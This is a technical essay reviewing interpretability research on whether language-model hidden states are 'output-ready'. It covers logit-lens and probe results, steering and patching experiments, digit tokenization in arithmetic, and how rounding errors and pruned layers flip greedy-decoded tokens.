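Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, studied questions whose answer isn't in the input, such as the main religion of Thailand. Llama-3.2-3B answered 21.3% of them correctly in five languages other than English. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed the correct English answer around layer 21 of 28, but the right word in the target language never ranked first. In the other 78.3%, the English answer didn't rank first either. So most of these failures seem to happen before translation. Bafna and colleagues found the reverse for most language pairs in word translation.

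The failures that do happen late can look much like the "London" example. In *PolyFact* (2026), a model ranks "London" high in its later layers but fails to produce "Londres". In the cases *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes, the correct English answer often ranks first in the middle-to-upper layers before a wrong answer in the target language overtakes it.

A model might fail at this point because it can't translate the word. Lu and colleagues tested this by directly prompting Llama to translate the English answers, and 56.1% of its translations were correct. Llama could therefore translate many words that it failed to produce when answering questions, though there were also many it couldn't translate.

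The researchers then tried to improve how the model translates its internal English answers. They subtracted the average last-token state for factual questions from the average for translation prompts, and added the difference at layer 21 while the model answered questions. Among cases where the model had already reached the English answer, the share it translated correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The gains were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

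This is a good control because the added vector is the same for every question and language. It can't contain the Japanese word for Buddhism, so the model must have supplied the answer. At least for the answers recovered this way, the model had the information and failed only to convert it. Fine-tuning is weaker evidence because it can also teach the model new facts and words. *PolyFact* reports that training a model to answer consistently across languages lifted the target-language word above the English one.

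### Tokens after the next one

A state can also contain information about tokens the model will write later. That information shouldn't be output-ready yet. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", so a state that gave "York" the highest score would produce an error.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to recover "York" from the state at "in" in GPT-J-6B, a model with 28 layers. One method fitted linear maps from that state to the later token. Another inserted the state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. The best method also inserted the state, but replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens. At some middle layers, it matched the second token GPT-J would go on to write more than 48% of the time, much more often than the linear maps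 did.

But with this method, the researchers had already given the model "New" when it had to produce "York". Much of the method's success could come from predicting common token pairs. A table that predicts each token only from the one before it was right 20.1% of the time. The inserted state probably explains some of the method's advantage over the table, but GPT-J also encodes far more information about common phrases than the table does. Inserting a state from an unrelated text into the same trained prompt would separate these two effects, as the mismatched sentences did for translation.

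The test also favored easy text, because it used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The method recovered the token after that one 26% of the time when the model was less than 30% confident in its prediction, and 95% of the time when it was more than 90% confident. This suggests that the method works best inside names and set phrases.

In ordinary text, hidden states hold little information about tokens further ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three large models to predict the token eight places ahead. At every layer, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that this information declines rapidly with distance.

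### A rhyme at the end of the line

Rhyming couplets are an exception, because the first line constrains the last word of the second. Ma and Rui gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a linear probe on the hidden state at the line break predicted that word far better than probes had predicted ordinary text at the same distance.

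The model may not have chosen "night" by then. The input contains "fright", and the probe could predict a rhyme from a state that encodes only that word's sound. To test this, the researchers replaced the state at the line break with one from a version of the line that ends in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line rhyme with "fear" in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in any other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the state at "fright" itself worked in most of them, so these models apparently take the sound directly from that word when they generate the rhyme. The probe had decoded information at the line break that these models didn't use from that position.

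This test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is rough, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, but the difference between Gemma and the other models is still clear. In Gemma, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Even there, the experiment measured only whether the new line rhymed with "fear", so the model may have selected a sound at the line break and the word "appear" only later.

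### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether that choice would be correct
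- whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could combine information in ways that a linear probe can't. They were trained on chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on the corresponding base models. For length and reasoning steps, the predictions correlated strongly with what the chat models then wrote. For the other four properties, the predictions were better than random guessing, including on prompts from a different dataset.

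Random guessing is a weak baseline because the prompt already gives clues about the response. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story that begins beside a pond is more likely to include a duck. A better baseline would predict the same properties from the prompt text alone. In the earlier study of code correctness, prompt length alone predicted a good part of what the probe predicted.

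The word "planning" may be too strong, as sampling shows. The researchers always took the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one response. With sampling, the same prompt may lead to a parrot in one story and an owl in the next. The prompt's hidden states are identical in both runs, so they can contain the probability of each animal but not which one will be chosen.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and the chat models' estimates were much worse than the probes'. This resembles the counting failures, where a probe could read a number that the model didn't output. But asking for an estimate changed the prompt, and the researchers compared the estimate with the length of an answer to the original prompt.

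Probe accuracy for the story animal and for correctness fell partway through the response and recovered toward the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that models begin with an overall plan, turn to local details and then return to the plan. However, they applied probes trained on the prompt to these later positions, so the information may have been present throughout in directions that those probes didn't use. They did not establish whether any of this information influences the response.

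### How tokenization decides what must be ready

Whether a state is output-ready can depend on where one token ends and the next begins. Some models, including Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2, write numbers digit by digit. To complete 347 + 231 = 578, such a model needs only the 5 after "=". It produces the 7 and the 8 in two later passes, each with the earlier digits as input. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 have single tokens for numbers like 578, so they must produce all three digits in one pass. A state that strongly encodes the 5 but only weakly encodes the other digits would be output-ready in the first group but not in the second, where 578 must also score higher than 577 and 588.

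Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that what a model learns to compute depends on whether it is trained to output a number as separate digit tokens or as one token. Digit tokens let training correct each digit separately, while a single token gives one correction for the whole number, with no credit for getting only some digits right. The odds of randomly guessing a three-digit result are 1 in 1,000 either way, but digit tokens divide the task into three steps with odds of 1 in 10 each, which makes it a different learning problem.

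They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit sums and varied the input and output forms independently. To keep later digits from affecting earlier ones, they reversed every number, so the example became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes digits then starts with the 8, which depends only on 7 + 1.

| Output | First token | What the model must settle after "=" |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, reversed | 8 | The units digit |
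| Digits, usual order | 5 | The hundreds digit and any carry into it |
| One token | 578 (875 when reversed) | All three digits |

In models that wrote reversed digits, linear probes on the state at "=" could decode the units digit but stayed near chance for the tens and hundreds digits at every layer. In models that wrote a single token, all three digits became decodable by the last layer. Whether the input used digits or whole numbers made little difference.

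This design includes a control that the response-planning probes lack. The sum determines all three digits equally in every model, so if the probes were doing the addition, they should have recovered every digit in every model. But they could read the tens digit only where the model had to produce it in that pass. More flexible probes gave broadly the same results, which makes it less likely that the digit-writing models had computed the other digits in a form that linear probes miss.

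Writing digits in the usual order is harder because of carrying. In 347 + 258 = 605, the units add to 15, which carries 1 into the tens, and the tens then carry 1 into the hundreds. The model can't reliably predict the 6 without using the other columns, even though training at that step corrects only its prediction of the 6. When Baeumel and colleagues trained digit-writing models in this order, the probes' accuracy on the second digit rose from 11% to 29% with digits as input, and from 12% to 69% with whole numbers.

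Some of that increase could come from the carry alone. If there is a carry from the tens column, the most likely tens digit is 0, and if there isn't, it is 9. If digits are evenly distributed, guessing this way would be right 19% of the time. The 29% is therefore only modest evidence that the model has worked out the second digit, but 69% would be hard to reach without doing so. For the third digit, the probes reached 13% and 56%, so the models with digit input had hardly worked it out.

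These are tiny models trained only on addition, and large models may retain more than the next token requires. For example, Gemma4-12B encoded all of 52, but only the "5" was close to output-ready.

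## Information that can be read but does not drive the output

A model can give a wrong answer while its hidden state contains the right one. One possible reason is that the model hasn't finished converting the information into a form it can use for output, but there are others. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect on which models sometimes follow common sense instead of the evidence in the question. A linear probe gave the answer that fits the evidence about 97% of the time, while the model's output from the same hidden state was right about 50% of the time.

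The model may have the answer but fail to convert it, as when it never translates "London" into "Londres". The answer may also be in a form that no later component reads, or the probe may have learned something other than the answer. Different tests can distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the answer but doesn't convert it | Steer the model with a vector that doesn't contain the answer | The right answer appears |
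| Later components don't read the information | Replace the information with that from another prompt, or erase it | The output stays the same |
| The probe learned something else | Train the probe on random labels, on an untrained model or on the suspected shortcut alone | The score stays high |

Patching means replacing all or part of a state with its counterpart from another run, and ablation means deleting part of the state.

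### What else a probe can learn

A probe trained to recognize nouns may learn only which words are usually nouns. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that such a probe can score well by identifying the word, even if the model doesn't represent grammatical categories as such.

A control task tests for this. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "cabinet" might be A and "key" might be B, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe can learn them only by memorizing words. Researchers introduced control tasks to measure a probe's selectivity, which is how much better it does on the real labels than on the random ones (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

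*Steerable but Not Decodable* shows how misleading a probe's score can be without a control trained on shuffled labels. The probe, a small neural network, predicted an object's typical color from a model's hidden state. Across six models, the correct color was among its ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. But an identical network trained on shuffled colors succeeded 88% to 99% of the time, because ten guesses cover most common colors whatever the object is. When the task was to predict a word's first letter, the probe reached 91% on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and the control only 35%, so the probe must have used some information about the particular word.

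Control tasks don't catch every confound. A probe that predicts a model's mistakes may be detecting the model's confidence, which is already visible in the output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) used linear probes on Wikipedia text to predict the loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In the smallest GPT-2, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. This fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top token and the length of the hidden-state vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 44% to 76%).

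The remaining correlation was about 0.10 in three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in six other Pythia configurations. The 60.3% applies to probes that predict loss and may not hold for probes that read a count or a name. Still, it means researchers need to compare an error probe with the model's own confidence before concluding that the model has knowledge that doesn't appear in its output.

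### A right value beside a wrong one

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report a value that appears earlier in the prompt. A typical prompt sets one variable to "apple" and another to "banana", with hundreds of filler tokens after each, and then asks for the value of the first. The filler repeats the competing word, "banana", 12 times. A harder version gives one variable three values in turn and asks for the first.

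Each value was one of about 50 single tokens, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on new prompts where the model had chosen the wrong value.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two variables | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
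| First of three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9% comes from the setting where the model did best. In the settings where the model always failed, the probe also failed on most prompts. The right value may often never have reached the last position in these settings, in which case conversion can't help.

The probe may have learned to discount the repeated word. Ruling out the model's wrong choice can't explain the probe's success, since that only improves a guess from 1 in 50 to 1 in 49. The last state determines every logit, so if "apple" is a close second to "banana", a probe can learn to subtract the advantage that repetition gives to "banana". In another run of the two-variable task with 256 filler tokens, the right value's logit was on average 1.8 below the highest competing logit, which makes the competing token about six times as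 probable. With 512 filler tokens, the gap was 7.3. At least with 256 filler tokens, the right value seems to be in a usable form but too weak, much like "yes" in the three-token example, where "the" scored higher.

Karim and colleagues also express the gap in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the right value, H the last hidden state and Y the model's choice among the candidates, then

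routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

The ratio can't exceed 1, because the model computes Y from H alone. If a probe's guess has more information about V than Y does, the model has provably discarded some of the information in H. This is true whether the value was almost strong enough to determine the output or no component could read it, so the proof doesn't show which explanation is right.

To locate the error, the researchers patched parts of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a related chat model. They took one component's output from a run with random filler, where the model would answer correctly, and inserted it into a run with the repeated competitor. Patching attention in layer 33 of 36 restored 18% of the right value's lost advantage over the competitor. Patching the last MLP made the error worse by about the same amount.

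Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the right value and late MLPs corrupt it. The attention result fits this account, but the MLP result is harder to interpret. If the last MLP had caused the error, replacing its output with that from a successful run should have helped. But the output from the successful run favored the rival more than the output from the failed run did.

On the two-variable task with 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can report a value that appears nearby, but not that, without the reminders, it could have used whatever trace of the value its hidden state contained.

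### Why deleting one direction is not enough

A common test of whether a model uses information is to delete the direction that the probe reads. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Researchers who try to remove information from a model often conclude that the model needed it if accuracy drops, and that the model never used it if accuracy doesn't drop. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there after the attempted removal.

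Suppose a hidden state contains the same answer twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. The model also fails if its later layers use the first entry, but its output stays the same if they use the second. The deletion therefore shows which copy the model uses, but not whether it needs the answer to produce its output.

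Jiang tested this on small four-layer models, both transformers and recurrent networks. Depending on the task, the models had to track whether the string so far contained an odd or even number of ones, the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, or the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

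A stronger test repeats the deletion, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance or the method reaches a limit. Removing up to 100 of 128 dimensions can damage a model whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the result with removing the same number of random dimensions. On the odd-even and reordering tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was deleted. After repeated deletion, they lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine out of ten combinations of task and model. Random deletions reduced it by at most 4%, so the models had depended on the information even though deleting one direction had little effect.

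The erasure was often incomplete. In several cases the search stopped at 100 directions while a new probe could still partly decode the answer, so a full erasure might have reduced accuracy further. On the bracket task, removing 100 random dimensions was enough to lower the transformer's accuracy above chance by 59%. The comparison is clearer with a limit of 32, where removing the probe's directions lowered it by 83% and removing random ones lowered it by 4%.

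In one run with the opposite result, Jiang removed 23 directions from a recurrent model on the odd-even task. A new linear probe then did no better than chance, but the model's accuracy didn't change. The answer may have survived in a nonlinear form, which this method can't rule out.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also be a poor guide to where the model most depends on the information. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction.

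### Decodable steps that the answer does not pass through

Probes can also find the intermediate steps of a calculation that the model doesn't use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Given the number N, the base B and the digit's position D, counted from zero at the right, the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

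The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and mod B means the remainder after dividing by B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the model divides 255 by 16, rounds down and answers 15. The models were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base that weren't in their training data.

The probes seemed to show that the models followed this formula. At the position of D in the prompt, they recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96. A regression on N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so simple correlations with the input could not fully explain the probes' accuracy. But probes on untrained networks with random weights also recovered these quantities well, in some cases nearly as well as probes on the trained models. Even random layers combine their inputs nonlinearly, which can be enough for a linear probe to recover such quantities.

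Darade and Thorat then tested what information the model uses from that position. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read there with those from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different N or a different B, the answer never changed, although the quotient depends on both. When the other prompt had a different D, the model gave that prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore took only the digit's position from those states, even though a probe could read the whole quotient there.

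The model might still compute a quotient somewhere else. A search for a smaller set of attention connections found that about a fifth of them preserved most of the accuracy, reaching 93.4%. In this set, N, B and D reached the answer positions along mostly separate routes. If the model combines the three inputs only at those positions, the quotient that the probe found earlier is not an intermediate step toward the answer.

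Larger models show a milder version of this gap. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a linear map can recover a concept's parent category and whether the map's directions also control the words the model predicts. The maps did fairly well on both tests in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 14B, the map often recovered the parent category, but its directions had little control over the output.

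### The small part of a concept that a model can report

A model's representation of a concept may have one part that affects what the model says about it and a much larger part that doesn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by splitting a concept's vector in two. To get the vector for soccer, for example, the researchers recorded Claude's hidden state just before its reply to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.

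They then approximated this vector with a sum of up to 16 Jacobian lens directions, each of which makes a particular token more likely on average. This sum accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced one part of the chosen item's vector with the matching part of another item's vector. Replacing the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder.

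Even that 5% disappeared when the researchers held the state's components along the relevant lens directions at their normal values in all later layers. Swapping the remainder had apparently influenced the answer only by causing later layers to write the new item along those directions.

This experiment probably exaggerates how different the two parts are in normal use. A part with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, but the researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. The result therefore shows how strongly each part affects the answer per unit of length. The lens directions also have a built-in advantage because the researchers calculated them from their effects on output tokens.

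A second experiment is less open to that objection, because the swapped concept wasn't the answer. The model was given 90 two-step questions in which it had to identify an unstated concept, such as China, before it could answer. The researchers averaged hidden states over other prompts that implied the concept to get a vector for it. Swapping the lens part of this vector changed the model's top answer to match the new concept in 61% of trials, though that part explained only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the rest of the vector changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens components at their normal values. Most of what a probe could read about the concept therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

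Whether a model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with that for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often for all these tasks, so the lens reading alone couldn't predict whether the model would use that information.

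A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When continuing text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines in about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed an answer of 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks. The model apparently keeps the length in one form for breaking lines and converts it to another to state a number.

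### When steering fails to correct an error

If a probe can detect that a model is about to make a mistake, an obvious remedy is to push the model's hidden states in the opposite direction. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions. The study focuses on "overthinking", Liu's term for cases where the model gives a wrong answer after a long explanation, even though it answers the same question correctly in at least six out of ten attempts.

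A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind of error. It detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5%.

Liu then tested 29 versions of steering, including directions from the probe, differences between average states and changes to several layers at once. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. A general direction from wrong answers toward right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three versions that Liu examined in detail. The same code also worked for steering the model's tendency to refuse requests.

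The probe's information concerns the type of failure, which may not help correct an answer, since knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal whether the right one is B or D. A fixed vector shifts the hidden state in the same direction for every question. It can still help if the right answer is already available to later layers and only a general change is needed, as with the vector that helped Llama translate its English answers. Here, the right answer may not have been available to those layers.

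Liu suggests instead that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for the task. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. A small neural network trained to modify the states did slightly better than fixed vectors, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. This suggests that adjusting the change to each question helps slightly.

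Information that the model doesn't use may still be useful to a program that reads the model's states. Liu trained a separate probe to predict whether an answer was correct, then kept only the 60% of test answers that the probe rated highest. This raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

### Patching states from written reasoning

Patching can test whether a hidden state is useful without first finding a direction in it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applies patching to school math problems. A model first reasons step by step in writing. It then gets the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and a hidden state from the first run replaces one in the second. For almost every question, at least one patch led to the right answer, even when the written reasoning had reached a wrong answer.

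That standard is generous, because there are hundreds of states to try for each question. When random vectors of the same length replaced the states that had worked, 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer. So about a fifth of the successful patches needed only some disturbance, while the rest depended on what the state contained.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks and scored each state separately. They patched each state into the last token of the direct prompt, at one of three late layers. With these patches, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly for 17% of states and Qwen2.5 7B for 28%. Without patching, the models answered 46% and 52% of direct prompts correctly, so patching lowered accuracy on average. A linear probe could still predict which states would work, with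 an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

For each question, they then averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that hadn't. Turning the direct prompt's last state to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length, had a large effect:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
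| Direct answer, turned toward the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, turned toward the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

Some of the improvement may come from how the states were selected, rather than from answers the model already had but did not output. The researchers used the correct answers to choose which states to average. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, they chose states that made the model say B, even if some did so by accident. The average of those states may then contain "B". Turning the state toward the average of the unsuccessful states cut accuracy to 9% and 16%, which we would also expect if the selection supplied the answer. Repeating the procedure with a chosen wrong answer would show how much of the improvement comes from the selection.

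An accidental match is less likely in arithmetic, where there are many possible answers, but the model often wrote out part of the calculation after the change. On the school math problems, Llama produced 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 for full written reasoning. In one example it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71"; without the change, it had answered 121 to the direct prompt. The direction had made the model calculate, so the state didn't need to contain the final answer.

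The task's average direction, which contains no single question's answer, gave no improvement. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt, but accuracy did not change. These results suggest that direct answers often fail because the model hasn't done the necessary computation, and that a conversion at the output can't replace it.

### Steering where a lens finds no answer

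Function vectors can steer a model even when a lens decodes no answer from its states. Researchers build a function vector by taking the model's average state after prompts with 15 worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracting its average state after prompts without examples.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* covers 12 tasks in six models, with eight phrasings of each task. It builds a vector from one phrasing and tests it on another, for a total of 4,032 combinations. The vectors usually still worked on the new phrasing. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for capitals produced the right answer 67% of the time on their original phrasing and 63% on other phrasings, a much smaller drop than would be expected if they were tied to particular wording.

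Applying the logit lens didn't reveal what these vectors did. Even when a vector steered the model with over 90% accuracy, its highest-scoring tokens were mostly meaningless fragments. This makes sense if the vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", that later layers carry out. The vectors also worked best when added early, often between layers 2 and 8, while answers became readable only near the end of the model.

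The largest reported gaps between steering and decoding are less convincing. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering succeeded 88% of the time, while the logit lens ranked the right token in its top ten only 5.6% of the time at its best layer, layer 32. That is the model's last layer, where the lens should nearly match the model's own next-token ranking. A model of this size should easily complete "The capital of France is", so the 5.6% probably reflects a problem with the scoring. The lens was scored on one particular token, whereas steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. Small differences, such as whether a token begins with a space, could also affect the lens score.

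The lens also read states without the added vector, so the model had not yet received the instruction. When the lens was applied after steering, the results varied by model. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of object colors in the lens's top ten rose from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, capitals stayed below 8% even after successful steering, though the scoring problem may affect this figure too. In Mistral, at least, the missing answer became output-ready once the vector specified the task.

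## How a small change in the hidden state becomes a different token

A hidden state can be output-ready by a very small margin. If the correct token's logit is only 0.04 above the next highest, a slight disturbance can put another token first, even if the disturbance is far too weak to change a probe's answer on the same state. Rounding errors, skipped layers and researchers' edits all cause such disturbances. Whether the token changes depends on how the disturbance shifts the logits relative to each other, not just on its size.

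### From logits to probabilities

Suppose a disturbance changes each token's logit from z(v) to z(v) + Δz(v). Write p for the probabilities before the change and q for those after it. In the softmax at temperature T, this multiplies each token's share by e^(Δz(v)/T). Dividing by the new total gives

q(v) = p(v) e^(Δz(v)/T) / E[e^(Δz/T)]

where E is the average over the vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log(p(v)/q(v)) with the same weights. Substituting the formula for q gives

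KL(p‖q) = log E[e^(Δz/T)] − E[Δz]/T

So far this is exact. If the changes are small, the first term is approximately E[Δz]/T plus half the variance of Δz/T. The averages cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(Δz) / (2T²)

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, use this result to explain how removing layers affects a model's output. Var_p(Δz) is the variance of the logit changes, again weighted by p. It can also be written as a sum over pairs of tokens:

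Var_p(Δz) = sum of p(v) p(v′) (Δz(v) − Δz(v′))²

Only differences between tokens' logit changes appear here, each weighted by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Two tokens at 50% each have a weight of 0.25, while two at 0.01% each have a weight of 0.00000001, so in practice only differences among probable tokens matter.

The approximation gets worse as the changes grow. If the logits of two equally likely tokens move by 1 in opposite directions, the formula gives 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the true divergence is 0.43. If they move by 3, the formula gives 4.5 nats, and the true divergence is 2.3. When He and colleagues removed single attention layers from a model, the estimate closely matched the measured divergence.

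### Two likely tokens and two unlikely ones

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. Suppose "cup" has a probability of about 51%, "glass" about 49%, and "river" and "engine" 0.01% each. At a temperature of 1, the logit of "cup" is then higher than that of "glass" by log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Each of the three changes below moves two logits by 0.03.

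| Change | "Cup" and "glass" afterwards | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| "Cup" down, "glass" up | 49.5% and 50.5% | 0.00045 |
| "Cup" and "glass" both up | 51% and 49% | 0.00000009 |
| "River" down, "engine" up | 51% and 49% | 0.00000009 |

The first change has about 5,000 times the effect of the others, and it is the only one that reverses the order of the two leading tokens. With random sampling, it makes "cup" only 1.5 percentage points less likely. With greedy decoding, however, the model now always writes "glass" instead of "cup". The KL divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, but not whether a different token is now the most likely.

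That depends on the gap between the tokens. A rival v overtakes the leading token y exactly when

Δz(v) − Δz(y) > z(y) − z(v)

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition to explain why a model can give different outputs in different number formats. Lowering the temperature can't prevent the token from changing, because it enlarges the gap and the disturbance by the same factor.

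### Rounding errors that change the token

Rounding errors are a good test of this condition because they slightly disturb every state. Du and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and the more coarsely rounded BF16. TinyLlama-1.1B's outputs differed between the two formats on 59 of 100 school math problems. The researchers compared the step where these outputs first differed with a matching step in the 41 problems where the outputs were identical.

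| Average at that step | Outputs differ | Outputs identical |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states at layer 21 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Distance between logits | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.04 | 5.73 |

The errors were slightly larger at steps where the token stayed the same. Selecting steps where the token changed should favor small gaps, but it would also have favored large errors if their size determined whether the token changed.

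A typical logit changed by about 0.026, so the 0.03 in the milk example is realistic. Du and colleagues estimate that most of this error comes from rounding in the multiplication by the unembedding, not from the layers below. When the gap was under 0.001, they repeated that multiplication in a more precise 32-bit format, which raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63%. Recomputing the logits of only the top two tokens helped just as much as recomputing all 32,000, as the pair formula suggests.

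BF16 can also erase a small gap between logits. Between 16 and 32, it can store only multiples of 0.125, so two nearby logits may round to the same value. In 30 of the 59 problems, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares the same model on different types of processor and reports that, in BF16, the median gap at the first token where the outputs differed was 0.125.

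Errors of this size leave most tokens unchanged. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding matters only where several tokens have significant probabilities, while probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move. But at some points in a long answer, the top two tokens will have nearly equal probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this happens often in reasoning models.

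### Does the softmax amplify errors?

Removing part of a layer usually disturbs the hidden state much more than rounding does. He et al. removed one attention or MLP layer at a time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the rest of the model ran normally. They compared the hidden state at that point with and without the removed part, then applied the logit lens to both states and compared the resulting logits and probabilities.

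The cosine similarity stayed high for hidden states, except at the first and last layers, and was about as high for logits, but it fluctuated strongly for probabilities. He et al. conclude that the softmax amplifies the error. They see this as one reason why models with layers removed can still answer multiple-choice questions but often fail to generate text.

For most layers, these aren't the probabilities the model would output, because later layers would still process the state and might correct the error or make it worse. The comparison still shows how differently the three measures can respond to the same disturbance.

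The word "amplifies" is misleading if it means that the softmax creates the error. The softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so if a different one comes first in the probabilities, it already came first in the logits. Nor does the softmax enlarge distances at the usual temperature. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that

‖q − p‖ ≤ ‖Δz‖ / (2T)

where the bars mean the length of a vector. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities therefore move at most half as far as the logits. The softmax can increase the distance only at temperatures below 0.5.

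Cosine similarity gives a different impression because it measures changes relative to the length of the whole vector. For a small change, He and colleagues show that

1 − cos(z, z + Δz) ≈ ‖Δz⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²)

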